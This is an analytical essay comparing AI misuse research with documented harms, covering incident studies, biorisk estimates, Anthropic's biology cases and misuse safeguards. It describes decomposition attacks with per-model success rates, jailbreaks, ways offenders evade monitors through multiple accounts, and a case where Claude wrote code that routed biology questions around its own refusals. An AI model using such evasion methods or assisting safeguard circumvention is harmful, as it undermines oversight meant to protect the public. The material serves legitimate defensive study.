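The gap for researchers is only five percentage points, and the labelling may have produced some of it. People labelled the researchers' risks, while GPT-4o labelled the incidents. When the team tested GPT-4o on the researchers' risks, it put 32 of the 967 (3.3%) under malicious use where people had chosen a different label. If it did the same with the incidents, and didn't miss a similar number of real cases, the true gap would be less than two points. Rao and colleagues reply that many of these disagreements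 weren't errors, because the categories overlap. That is fair, but the overlap also makes a five-point difference weak evidence of a real gap.

The repository also doesn't measure how much research each risk receives, because it only lists concerns. A framework that mentions fraud and jailbreaks once each gives them equal weight, even if researchers have written hundreds of papers on one and a handful on the other.

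### How the harm came about

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) has the results most relevant to jailbreaks, though it doesn't count research. For 499 incidents from two public databases, two of the researchers recorded who was harmed, what the harm was and what had gone wrong. They could assign more than one cause to an incident.

Malicious use was recorded as a cause in 198 incidents, or 40%. Weakness against adversarial prompting was recorded 19 times and failure of a safety guardrail 13 times, so at most 32 incidents, or 6%, were recorded as having either cause.

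The 6% figure may understate how much of the problem jailbreak research addresses, because journalists seldom see the prompts. A reporter can often establish that a video of a politician is fake, but not whether its maker had to get around a filter first. The researchers also expect problems with guardrails to be underreported, since companies have little incentive to publicise them.

The 198 cases also combine situations that need different responses. The offender may have used an undiscovered jailbreak, chosen a tool with no relevant safeguard, or made a request that any system would accept. Better resistance to jailbreaks helps only in the first situation. Many of the malicious cases involved deepfakes, and whenever Li and colleagues could identify the tool behind a fake nude image, it was built on an open-source model. This suggests that tools without safeguards were a large part of the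 problem, but the study gives no estimate of how large.

Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the AI system, which is another reason to doubt Google's argument that a jailbreak matters only to the person who types it.

### How the record has changed since 2024

An earlier study, *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), found an even sharper contrast between attacks on AI systems and ordinary misuse. It collected 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. Its authors worked at Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, Jigsaw and Google.org.

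In nearly nine out of ten misuse cases, people exploited capabilities that AI systems readily offered, and needed little technical skill. Impersonation was the most common tactic. In one case, a finance worker transferred $25 million after AI-generated likenesses of his colleagues told him to on a video call.

The remaining cases were attacks on AI systems. Researchers had carried out nearly all of these, including every prompt injection and jailbreak in the collection, to demonstrate a weakness. The study found only two real-world attacks. One was a tool that lets artists alter their images to damage any model trained on them without permission, and the other was a chatbot with its restrictions removed. Neither was much like the attacks that concern most robustness researchers.

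The team also counted how often each tactic served each goal. Attempts to influence public opinion accounted for 27% of these counts, making money from products and services for 21%, and fraud for 18%. Cyberattacks accounted for 1.2%.

By 2026, cyberattacks had become one of the best-documented forms of misuse, with 832 banned accounts in Anthropic's study alone. Real offenders were also attacking AI systems, so such attacks no longer happened almost entirely in research. GTG-50020 used a prompt injection to steal an AI vendor's keys, Microsoft accused Storm-2139 of defeating its image filters, and forum members looked for working jailbreaks.

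Some of this change comes from better sources. Media coverage tends to include incidents like a deepfake of a president and miss those like a hacker debugging a script with a chatbot. OpenAI's first threat report, on state-affiliated hackers, appeared within the period that Marchal and colleagues covered, but a journalist could not have observed those hackers' requests. Marchal and colleagues themselves warned that jailbreaks might be happening without publicity.

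Their main finding has held up better outside cyberattacks. The dating-app fraud, the Cambodian scams and many of the sexualised images made with Grok required little or no technical attack on the model. The older complaint that real attackers don't compute gradients was made about different systems, but it also fits these cases.

### Newer counts of research

The studies by Piao, Rao and their colleagues stop at about the end of 2024. The newer *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 at ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. None of the ten was among the four security conferences that Piao and colleagues used.

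Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The conferences also grew, so the number of safety papers rose from about 35 to about 1,300. Well over half of the 2,182 safety papers from the whole period appeared in 2025. Recorded incidents grew more slowly. The AI Incident Database had fewer than 100 a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

Research on safety has therefore expanded quickly, but not all of these papers are about misuse, because Silva's definition also includes work on interpreting models, aligning them with human aims and keeping control of them. It puts research on the robustness of narrower systems, such as image classifiers, in another category. Finding out how many papers deal with fraud would require a separate count.

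Silva also found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements, and that only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Only eight safety papers mentioned race. These results support Silva's larger argument that safety researchers study catastrophic risks and leave racism to another field. Silva specified in advance which results would contradict this argument, which makes the finding more credible.

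The 11% may be too low, because the classification used only titles and abstracts. A paper on refusals may discuss scam victims in its introduction without mentioning them in the abstract. The 94% is more reliable, because researchers usually describe their main method in the abstract. It is also consistent with the standard jailbreak experiment.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* reports that papers on responsible AI at leading conferences rose by 28.8%, from 992 in 2023 to 1,278 in 2024. Over the same year, the total number of papers at Silva's ten conferences rose by 35%. If the two lists of conferences are similar, responsible AI's share of papers fell slightly even though the number of papers on it grew.

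All these figures count papers, not money or staff. A company can spend heavily on safeguards without publishing anything, and much of the work on account bans and monitoring probably goes unpublished. A count of papers will therefore exaggerate the share of effort that goes into jailbreaks, which academics can study with an ordinary account and a modest budget. Monitoring real users requires data that companies rarely share.

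### What experts say they want to study

Published papers reflect decisions made a year or more earlier, so research agendas give a better idea of where the field is going. In May 2026, more than 100 people from AI companies, universities, governments and civil society in 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical safety research.

The agenda responds quite directly to documented misuse. It identifies cyberattacks and sexual abuse material, including "nudification", as the areas where misuse has grown most. It also gives much more prominence than the previous year's version to helping society withstand misuse and recover from it, on the grounds that prevention has failed too often.

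The agenda's priorities fall into seven policy areas:

- cyber misuse;
- biological and chemical security;
- child safety and image-based abuse;
- mental health and consumer protection;
- AI agents in the economy;
- open-weight models;
- loss of control over AI systems.

Neither fraud nor influence operations has its own area on the list, although both feature heavily in company reports, and fraud accounts for most of the losses in complaints to the FBI that mention AI. The consumer-protection area mainly covers chatbots that harm vulnerable users. State surveillance is also missing from the list.

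The omission may be reasonable for a technical agenda. If a scammer's requests look like ordinary translation, banks and messaging services may have more to contribute than AI researchers. But some of the agenda's technical proposals, such as monitoring groups of AI agents for coordinated misuse, could also apply to fraud, and the dating-app operation would be an obvious case to test them on.

The agenda also describes the science of preventing sexual images of children as fairly mature, and says the main obstacles are getting companies to adopt common standards and making safeguards hard to remove from open models. More generally, it says existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. If so, a problem with many victims may need companies to use what researchers have already found, rather than more research.

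### What a mismatch in counts proves

Suppose that one problem causes 80% of the harm and attracts 20% of the papers. Many people would conclude that researchers should move to it. But the benefit of another paper depends on more than the size of the problem:

benefit of one more paper = harm from the problem × share of that harm the paper would prevent

Suppose fraud costs victims $100 million a year and is the subject of ten papers, while sexual extortion costs victims $20 million a year and is the subject of 90. If the next paper on fraud would prevent 0.01% of fraud losses, it would save victims $10,000 a year. If the next paper on extortion would prevent 0.1% of extortion losses, it would save them $20,000 a year. The extortion paper would prevent twice as much loss, even though extortion already has 90% of the papers and accounts for only a sixth of the losses.

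Further research is perhaps usually more productive on a neglected problem than on a popular one. The first few papers on a neglected problem often find easy improvements, while another paper on a popular one may raise a benchmark score by a point. This is the best reason to take a mismatch between research effort and documented harm seriously, but none of the studies measured what researchers could achieve.

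Incident counts are also a poor measure of harm. In Marchal and colleagues' collection, the $25 million video-call fraud and a misleading campaign image that few people believed each count as one case. In the FBI's figures, the average investment fraud that mentioned AI cost about 85 times as much as the average extortion. Financial loss is an incomplete measure too, because it leaves out most of what a child suffers from a fake nude image.

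Another problem is that Piao and colleagues classify papers by technique but incidents by result. An adversarial attack is a way of making a system fail, while discrimination and misinformation are possible results of that failure. A paper on making classifiers harder to fool could reduce toxic content, abuse images and weapons advice, but it would still count as a paper on adversarial attacks, a category with few incidents. The 64% and the 26% therefore aren't on the same scale, and the difference between them isn't meaningful.

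The share of malicious use also depends on which incidents are included. It is 22% in Rao and colleagues' sample and 40% in Li and colleagues', which covers only generative AI. The news bias in all these databases adds to the uncertainty. Even counts from the same database differ. Piao and colleagues counted 1,130 incidents up to December 2024, while Rao and colleagues counted 869 as of January 2025, most likely because one team downloaded the data later, after editors had added older cases.

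Fraud and impersonation appear prominently in media reports, incident databases, company investigations and complaints to the FBI. These sources have different biases, so their agreement is better evidence of a serious problem than any single percentage. Much of this misuse involves no known attack on a model, so a researcher who cites the total number of misuse incidents to justify work on jailbreaks is claiming too much.

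A better study would compare misuse and research by safeguard. Researchers could take a random sample of misuse cases, identify which safeguards had a realistic chance of interrupting each one, and count the papers that test those safeguards. To do this properly, they would need the offender's requests to the AI system. Public databases seldom include these requests, but AI companies have them for the cases they catch.

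## When should research look beyond the harms already seen?

Even a perfect sample of misuse cases would leave out misuse that hasn't happened yet. No biological attack on the public record involved help from an AI system, so a researcher who set priorities from the record alone would spend nothing on preventing one. AI companies have acted without waiting for such an attack. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added safeguards against weapons work as a precaution, because the model might have helped people with only a basic scientific education do such work.

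Whether such precautions deserve scarce research effort depends partly on how likely an attack is, and the absence of past attacks is weak evidence of that.

### How little a clean record proves

Suppose that attacks occur independently of one another, at a constant average rate of r a year. The chance of seeing none in T years is then e^(−rT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

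e^(−rT) = 0.05, so rT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/T

After three years without an attack, the upper bound on the attack rate is one a year. Lowering it to one attack in 10,000 years would take 30,000 years without an attack.

The relevant record for AI is shorter than three years. If it starts in May 2025, when Anthropic first thought a model might give novices real help, it covers about 19 months, and the upper bound on the rate of attacks is almost two a year.

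Two attacks a year is only an upper bound, and hardly anyone expects a rate that high. Biological attacks with mass casualties were extremely rare before AI, so that rate would mean AI had already made them far more common. Confidence that the true rate is lower comes from this longer history, and the clean AI record adds very little to it. Three years without an attack would have a 74% chance if the true rate were one attack in ten years, and an almost 100% chance if it were one in 10,000 years. Someone who initially thought these two rates equally likely should therefore give the lower one a probability of only 57% after three clean years.

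The calculation also assumes that people would recognise every attack. If they recognised only half, the bound would double to 6/T. Anthropic points out that a deliberate release of chikungunya would be hard to distinguish from a natural outbreak, because the virus already circulates. The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, because the models of late 2026 are much more capable than those of 2025.

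A lack of reported misuse doesn't prove that safeguards are working, even though working safeguards would produce the same record. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's biological classifiers did not run on those chats between May 2025 and April 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. After disclosing it, the company raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though it still rated that risk no higher than "low". The gap may have done no harm, since paid contractors are presumably less likely than anonymous customers to want a weapon. But for eleven months, the lack of alarms falsely reassured Anthropic that the safeguard was working.

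### Comparing a common harm with a rare one

A harm that has never happened can still deserve more effort than one that happens every day. The usual way to compare them is to multiply how often each is expected to occur by how much damage it would do.

| | Expected events a year | Loss per event | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 10,000 | $5,000 | $50 million |
| Disaster, if its yearly chance is 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | $1 trillion | $100 million |
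| Disaster, if its yearly chance is 1 in 30,000 | 0.000033 | $1 trillion | $33 million |

If the disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, its expected harm is twice that of the frauds. At 1 in 30,000, its expected harm is smaller than theirs. Nobody could tell these two probabilities apart by waiting, so ranking the two harms depends on a judgement that the record can't settle.

Losses in fraud complaints to the FBI that mentioned AI totaled $893 million in 2025. A trillion-dollar disaster would need a yearly chance of about 1 in 1,100 to match that in expected losses, although the FBI's total is a poor measure of how much AI contributed.

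Disagreement among experts makes the comparison even less stable. Suppose one expert puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000. Their average is about 1 in 2,000, which gives an expected loss of $505 million a year. Almost all of that comes from the more worried expert's estimate, since the other's alone would give $10 million. Averaging is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, but it lets anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster dominate the result. At a minimum, there should be some evidence that the disaster is possible and that AI would make it more likely.

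As with fraud and sexual extortion, the choice also depends on how much of each loss the research would prevent. A project that prevented 2% of the frauds in the table would save $1 million a year, twice as much as an equally expensive project that cut the 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster by 0.5%.

Biology is the best test of this reasoning, because a single release of a biological agent could cause enormous harm and there is now evidence about who asks AI for help and what they gain from it.

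### The five biology cases

In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could contribute to biological weapons. It said that, to its knowledge, no private company had shared such evidence from its own platform before. It withheld the names of the countries and institutions and did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

| Research | What the biological classifier did | What Claude contributed |
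|---|---|---|
| Altering how chikungunya spreads and escapes immunity | Blocked every exchange about the grant application | Nothing to the application, but later some editing of research results |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Kept the work off the stronger models | Mostly clerical help, from two weak models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Did not block it | A complete grant application in about an hour |
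| Cataloguing animal venoms and designing new variants | Let the work through almost unimpeded | Help with building the catalogue and the design software |
| Redesigning toxins | Let the work through almost unimpeded | Help with the research and with progress reports |

In the chikungunya case, the relay platform's operator returned within days of the bans, and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions registered under new identities. The operator changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models, and built a test that failed if a question Claude would refuse still reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the operator presented it as a fix for excessive refusals.

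The chikungunya research also continued, even though the classifier had denied the researchers Claude's help with their funding application. Claude helped edit some of the results, which described the changes to the virus as a loss of function rather than a gain. Anthropic infers that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5 over several weeks. The danger would be considerable if the work succeeded, because related viruses have killed about half of people with confirmed infections but don't yet spread efficiently between people. Anthropic thinks the plan was at a very early stage, though the research group probably had samples of the virus. Anthropic says neither model can do expert-level biology, and a stronger one would have helped substantially more.

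The orthopoxvirus case suggests what that help might look like. A reseller's customer used Opus 5 to draft an entire application, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and contingency plans. The classifier did not intervene because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, a normal step towards a vaccine. But the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's defences. A competent laboratory could have written the application without AI, so the clearest gain was the time saved.

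Anthropic says its classifier let the venom and toxin work through "by design"; it was built with novices and known weapons in mind. Both projects had state support and mostly medical aims. The toxin researcher told Claude to keep the identities of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. That might be a sign of military secrecy, but scientists also have ordinary reasons to be vague about unpublished work.

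The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Anthropic's Jacob Klein, who said of the cases, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," but called it concerning that a military institution was doing such work. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who oversaw a review of American biosecurity preparedness under President Obama, read the cases before publication and saw them as real-world evidence for the concern that bad actors were covertly trying to use advanced AI.

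The cases are strong evidence that scientists linked to foreign states evade Anthropic's controls, but weak evidence that anyone wants a weapon, because scientists in countries where Claude is unavailable would probably evade the controls anyway to get a good research assistant. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity connected with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

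Anthropic replies that an innocent appearance isn't much reassurance. It cites Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, whose thousands of researchers mostly believed they were doing basic or defensive work. This example is a good reason to look at who employs a researcher as well as what the researcher asks. But if both suspicious and innocent behaviour count as signs of a hidden programme, no record could count as evidence against one. Anthropic is more careful in its own conclusion, and does not take the cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat that Claude has made worse.

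### What novices gained in a laboratory

The scientists in Anthropic's cases already had training and laboratories, but most biological safeguards aim to stop people who have neither. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps such people. The researchers gave 153 adults with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

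The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to a group that could use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a type widely used in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

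The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), so there was no sign that AI helped novices finish.

However, the trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

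The AI group made more partial progress, doing better on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. On the task of keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

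The participants' opinions also suggest that AI gave modest help. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

This is the best public evidence on whether AI helps novices in a laboratory, and it should lower the estimates of anyone who relied on exam-style benchmarks. But it doesn't rule out an effect large enough to matter. If the chance of a disaster rose in proportion to novices' success, the range from 0.74 to 2.62 could reverse an order like the one in the invented example. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They tested models from mid-2025, which makes the trial look too reassuring about today's models. However, they also supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask anyone to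 combine the steps into a complete project, so a real novice would face obstacles the participants did not.

### Anthropic's risk judgements in 2026

Companies can test new models much faster than anyone can repeat an eight-week trial. Anthropic compares the results against two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

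In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic put Opus 5, the model that drafted the orthopoxvirus application, on the same side of both thresholds in July, and did the same for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 that autumn. Some of these models may not have reached CB-1, because Anthropic often treats a model as CB-1 when it can't be sure that the model falls short.

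The evidence on Mythos 5.1, released between Opus 5 and the November models, shows how much these assessments depend on judgement. Anthropic asked experts to develop catastrophic scenarios with a version of the model that had its safeguards removed, then rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, the third gave it 0, and no expert gave it a 4. The model made errors of scale, presented guesses as figures and rarely produced new ideas, and people without expertise tended to carry its mistakes forward.

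Another exercise addressed the question behind CB-2 more directly. Five biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. The two teams that included a specialist in plant disease scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others'. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion said the task would have been impossible without the model. This suggests that the model can make up for much of a team's missing expertise, at least when planning a defence. Anthropic decided that the model was still below CB-2 because of its poor judgement and lack of originality, but applied its broader biological safeguards anyway.

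*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with the decision but criticises the evidence for it. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, so one person's score could change the result. Among three chemists, for example, a single 0 would lower the average score from 3 to 2. Anthropic also disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks. In one automated test, the review estimates, the human competitors had two to ten times the model's resources, which could make the model look weaker than it is. These are serious weaknesses in a judgement meant to substitute for a missing record of attacks.

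In November Anthropic also placed Mythos 5.2 below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a similar exercise with a 16-hour limit. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants Anthropic to specify what result would have changed it. That is a fair criticism, since a threshold without a number is easy to move after the results are in. He also doubts that these tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

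All these tests measure what a model could do for a willing attacker, but they can't show how many willing attackers there are, which affects the expected harm just as much.

### Rare disasters and present victims

Critics of this kind of research object that it draws money and talent away from harms that already have victims. AI-generated abuse images already harm children, and fraud victims lose their savings every day, while AI-assisted bioweapons have no known victims. Silva makes a version of this objection, complaining that safety researchers concentrate on catastrophe and leave racism to another field.

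The objection applies even if disaster is possible. People who work on fraud can see whether losses fall and change course if they don't, but people who work on an event that has never happened may spend years on a useless defence without finding out. Expert opinion is an unreliable substitute for that feedback. Before the novice trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. Both predictions were too high, and the large benefit they expected from AI did not appear.

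Precautions also harm people if the research they block would have led to treatments. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August because too many were false alarms, but continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic was evidently willing to allow most of the work that the original safeguards had stopped.

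People who favor looking ahead argue that evidence of a catastrophe arrives too late to prevent it. A bank can repay a customer and block the next fraudulent transfer, but nobody can undo the release of a virus that has begun to spread. Safeguards also take time to develop. If work on biological classifiers started after the first attack, they would not be ready for months or years, and the models that helped the attacker might still be available to others during that time.

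The record of cyberattacks gave warning before the worst cases, even though it was out of date. The threat reports of early 2024 would not have prepared anyone for the AI-run break-ins of 2026, but hackers progressed through many small, survivable cases first, which gave companies time to notice and respond.

The disagreement is therefore largely about whether small harms will come before large ones. They usually do in fraud and hacking, so researchers there can follow the record of observed misuse closely, as long as they update it often. But they have to act on weaker evidence, such as capability tests, trials with volunteers and failed attempts, when the first serious event could be a disaster. An epidemic from an engineered virus is one example. Poisoning with a toxin that doesn't spread from person to person is a less clear case, because the number of victims is more limited.

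This doesn't justify unlimited spending on biology. Anthropic's classifiers already seem to do fairly well on the requests they were built to stop, so improving them slightly might prevent less harm than putting the same effort into fraud. The orthopoxvirus, venom and toxin cases exposed a different weakness, which calls for checks on users more than a better classifier.

The choice is also less stark than the objection suggests. A virologist who tests biological safeguards would probably not otherwise be studying romance scams, so shifting funding to scams would not necessarily bring that expertise with it. The competition is more direct inside an AI company, where the same investigators may have to choose between a network of fake dating apps, whose victims can complain, and a suspicious grant application, which has no such victims.

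## Which safeguards would address the documented misuse?

Training models to refuse better would have stopped few of the offenders who made innocent-looking requests, lied about their purpose or used somebody else's account, because a model usually has only the current conversation to base that decision on. Other safeguards use more information, such as what else the user has asked for, who the user is or where a victim's money is going.

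### Stateful monitoring

The most direct test of stateful monitoring is *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), which set out to measure how much decomposition helps an attacker and whether a company could detect it. Existing test questions were unsuitable because weak models could already answer many of them and strong models often didn't refuse them. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, for example, answered more than 99.9% of the questions in a leading set on dangerous knowledge. People can get answers to such questions without an attack, so the questions can't be used to test whether a defence works.

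The researchers define uplift on a set of harmful tasks T as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

Here r_attack is the share of tasks that a strong, safeguarded model completes correctly under attack, and r_weak is the share that a weak model without safeguards completes when asked directly. If the rates are 60% and 25%, the uplift is 35 percentage points. The baseline is a weak model rather than no AI, which is realistic for an offender who can download such a model. But uplift therefore falls whenever free models improve, even if the strong model's safeguards stay the same.

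To find suitable questions, the team filtered candidates in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 rewrote existing biology questions to make them more harmful, which produced 4,800 candidates.
2. The team kept the 4,042 on which three strong models gave the same answer.
3. It kept the 1,227 that Claude refused.
4. It kept 50 that weak models got wrong in at least four of five attempts.

The starting number is uncertain because the paper's appendix describes three rounds totaling 7,500 candidates. The team also made 15 cybersecurity questions.

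In the decomposition attack, a weak model splits a question into harmless-looking parts, the strong model answers them, and the weak model combines the answers. The table gives the share of the 50 biology questions that each attack got right.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Best decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
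| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% |

Decomposition outperformed jailbreaks by far the most against GPT-5, the model that resisted jailbreaks best. Jailbreaks worked slightly better than decomposition against the models that refused least. GPT-5 refused almost all the original questions but answered 48.3% of the parts they were split into. A developer could therefore make great progress on jailbreak tests and still be vulnerable to decomposition.

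Guessing would get about 25% of the original four-choice questions right, so GPT-5's 50.6% would be an uplift of roughly 26 points. The set is small enough that each question is worth two points, and the team counted an answer as correct if the strong models agreed on it, though they could all be wrong. Gains were smaller on the cybersecurity questions, partly because the models refused fewer of those to begin with.

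The team then tried to detect the attacks. It measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful request as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. Llama Guard, judging one request at a time, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on decomposed requests. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76, respectively.

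Brown and colleagues got better results by judging users instead of individual requests. Their system keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however old, and a language model evaluates them together. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard. Users who mixed in many innocent requests could still cause many false alarms. The test users were also artificial, assembled from the two sets of questions, so the test can't measure how often the system would flag a real biologist.

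The system also assumes that a company can link all of a person's requests. The researchers argue that changing accounts costs money and may look suspicious. That might deter some individuals, but the man behind the fake news in rural Bangladesh used 29 accounts, and UNC5673 used software that pools accounts.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its monitor gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from any account. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reviews the most suspicious requests together and decides whether to block the latest one. Few requests need this review, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

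The team hid cyberattacks, each spread over several accounts, in simulated traffic. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor with the same rate of false alarms caught 55%. The advantage was larger when there were only ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, so it may shrink further on real services, which probably have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each attack. At a service with a million harmless conversations a day, a rate of 1.47% would mean wrongful refusals in 14,700 of them.

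Six testers who could see how the monitor worked then spent two months attacking it. Unexpectedly, it also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same jailbreak under different accounts. Stateful monitoring could therefore make repeated attempts riskier for attackers, who can start afresh each time if a monitor judges every attempt separately.

False alarms are the main weakness in later work too. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) found that monitors with access to the whole history beat monitors that judged one message at a time by 0.033 to 0.089 AUC on all nine models tested. But several of the better monitors still flagged between 15% and 57% of harmless counterparts to the harmful conversations before anything incriminating had happened, compared with the benchmark's allowance of 10%. A company could use such a monitor to decide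 which accounts its investigators review first, but not to ban people automatically.

*Magnet* (2026) suggests tracking what a user has gradually got the system to produce, rather than guessing the user's intent. This would suit cases like the Yemeni rocket project, which stretched over many sessions. This kind of stateful monitoring would also have had a good chance of catching the Iranian user who requested a phishing site in pieces, and perhaps Livelsberger. It would have revealed that one customer was running thousands of dating personas, but legal companion apps do that too.

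### Classifiers and probes

Checking every request with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of a service. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method from Google that uses probes, which are small classifiers applied to the numbers a model computes internally while processing a request. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the only added cost is running the probe. The team trained its probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks.

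The simplest probes, which score each token and take the average, did poorly on long documents. Suppose ten tokens in a document of 10,000 score 1 and the rest score 0. The average is 0.001, so the document looks harmless. A probe that takes the highest score instead would give it a 1. The team's new designs use versions of this idea and did better on long inputs without expensive training on them.

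Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model. The system allows a request if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper threshold, and sends anything in between to the language model. Sending 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. The best probe alone did about as well as a language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

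Google now uses such probes in Gemini. They take little enough compute to run on all traffic, and a stateful monitor could use their scores to select which requests to keep. However, the team found that the probes did little against attackers who adapt to them. The probes also examine only the request, so a convincing lie about a hacking contest may get past a probe as easily as it gets past the model.

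Anthropic has used its misuse records to decide what to detect. Guru and colleagues report that the company studied the 832 banned accounts and then extended its classifiers and probes to behaviour common among the highest-risk users. It is also working on ways to detect long autonomous operations. It now blocks clearly prohibited activity, such as ransomware development and mass data theft, in real time on its most capable models. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates would have been an obvious target for such a block, since their agents copied data from one company after another.

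Any classifier needs updating as attacks change. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly a detector becomes outdated, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own judgements, without new human labels, reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed over the period from 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless requests.

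That is an impressive improvement for little effort, but it relies on jailbreaks changing gradually. If the detector doesn't recognise a completely new method, it will label it harmless and then train on that wrong label. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system that attaches a suspected jailbreak to known harmful questions and checks whether a model answers them. It missed more jailbreaks overall but caught some new kinds that the first system missed.

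The study did not cover attackers who adapt to the detector or attacks spread over a conversation. Much of its data came from a public website, from which the researchers sampled jailbreaks in proportion to users' votes. The study is probably a better guide to the shared jailbreaks that forum members depend on than to a skilled attacker's private ones.

### Identity checks and trusted access

A security professional who wants to check that a patch fixes a flaw may need a program that exploits that flaw, and a criminal may need the same program. OpenAI and Anthropic can't distinguish the two by the request alone, so they now let people who prove their identity and profession use models with fewer restrictions.

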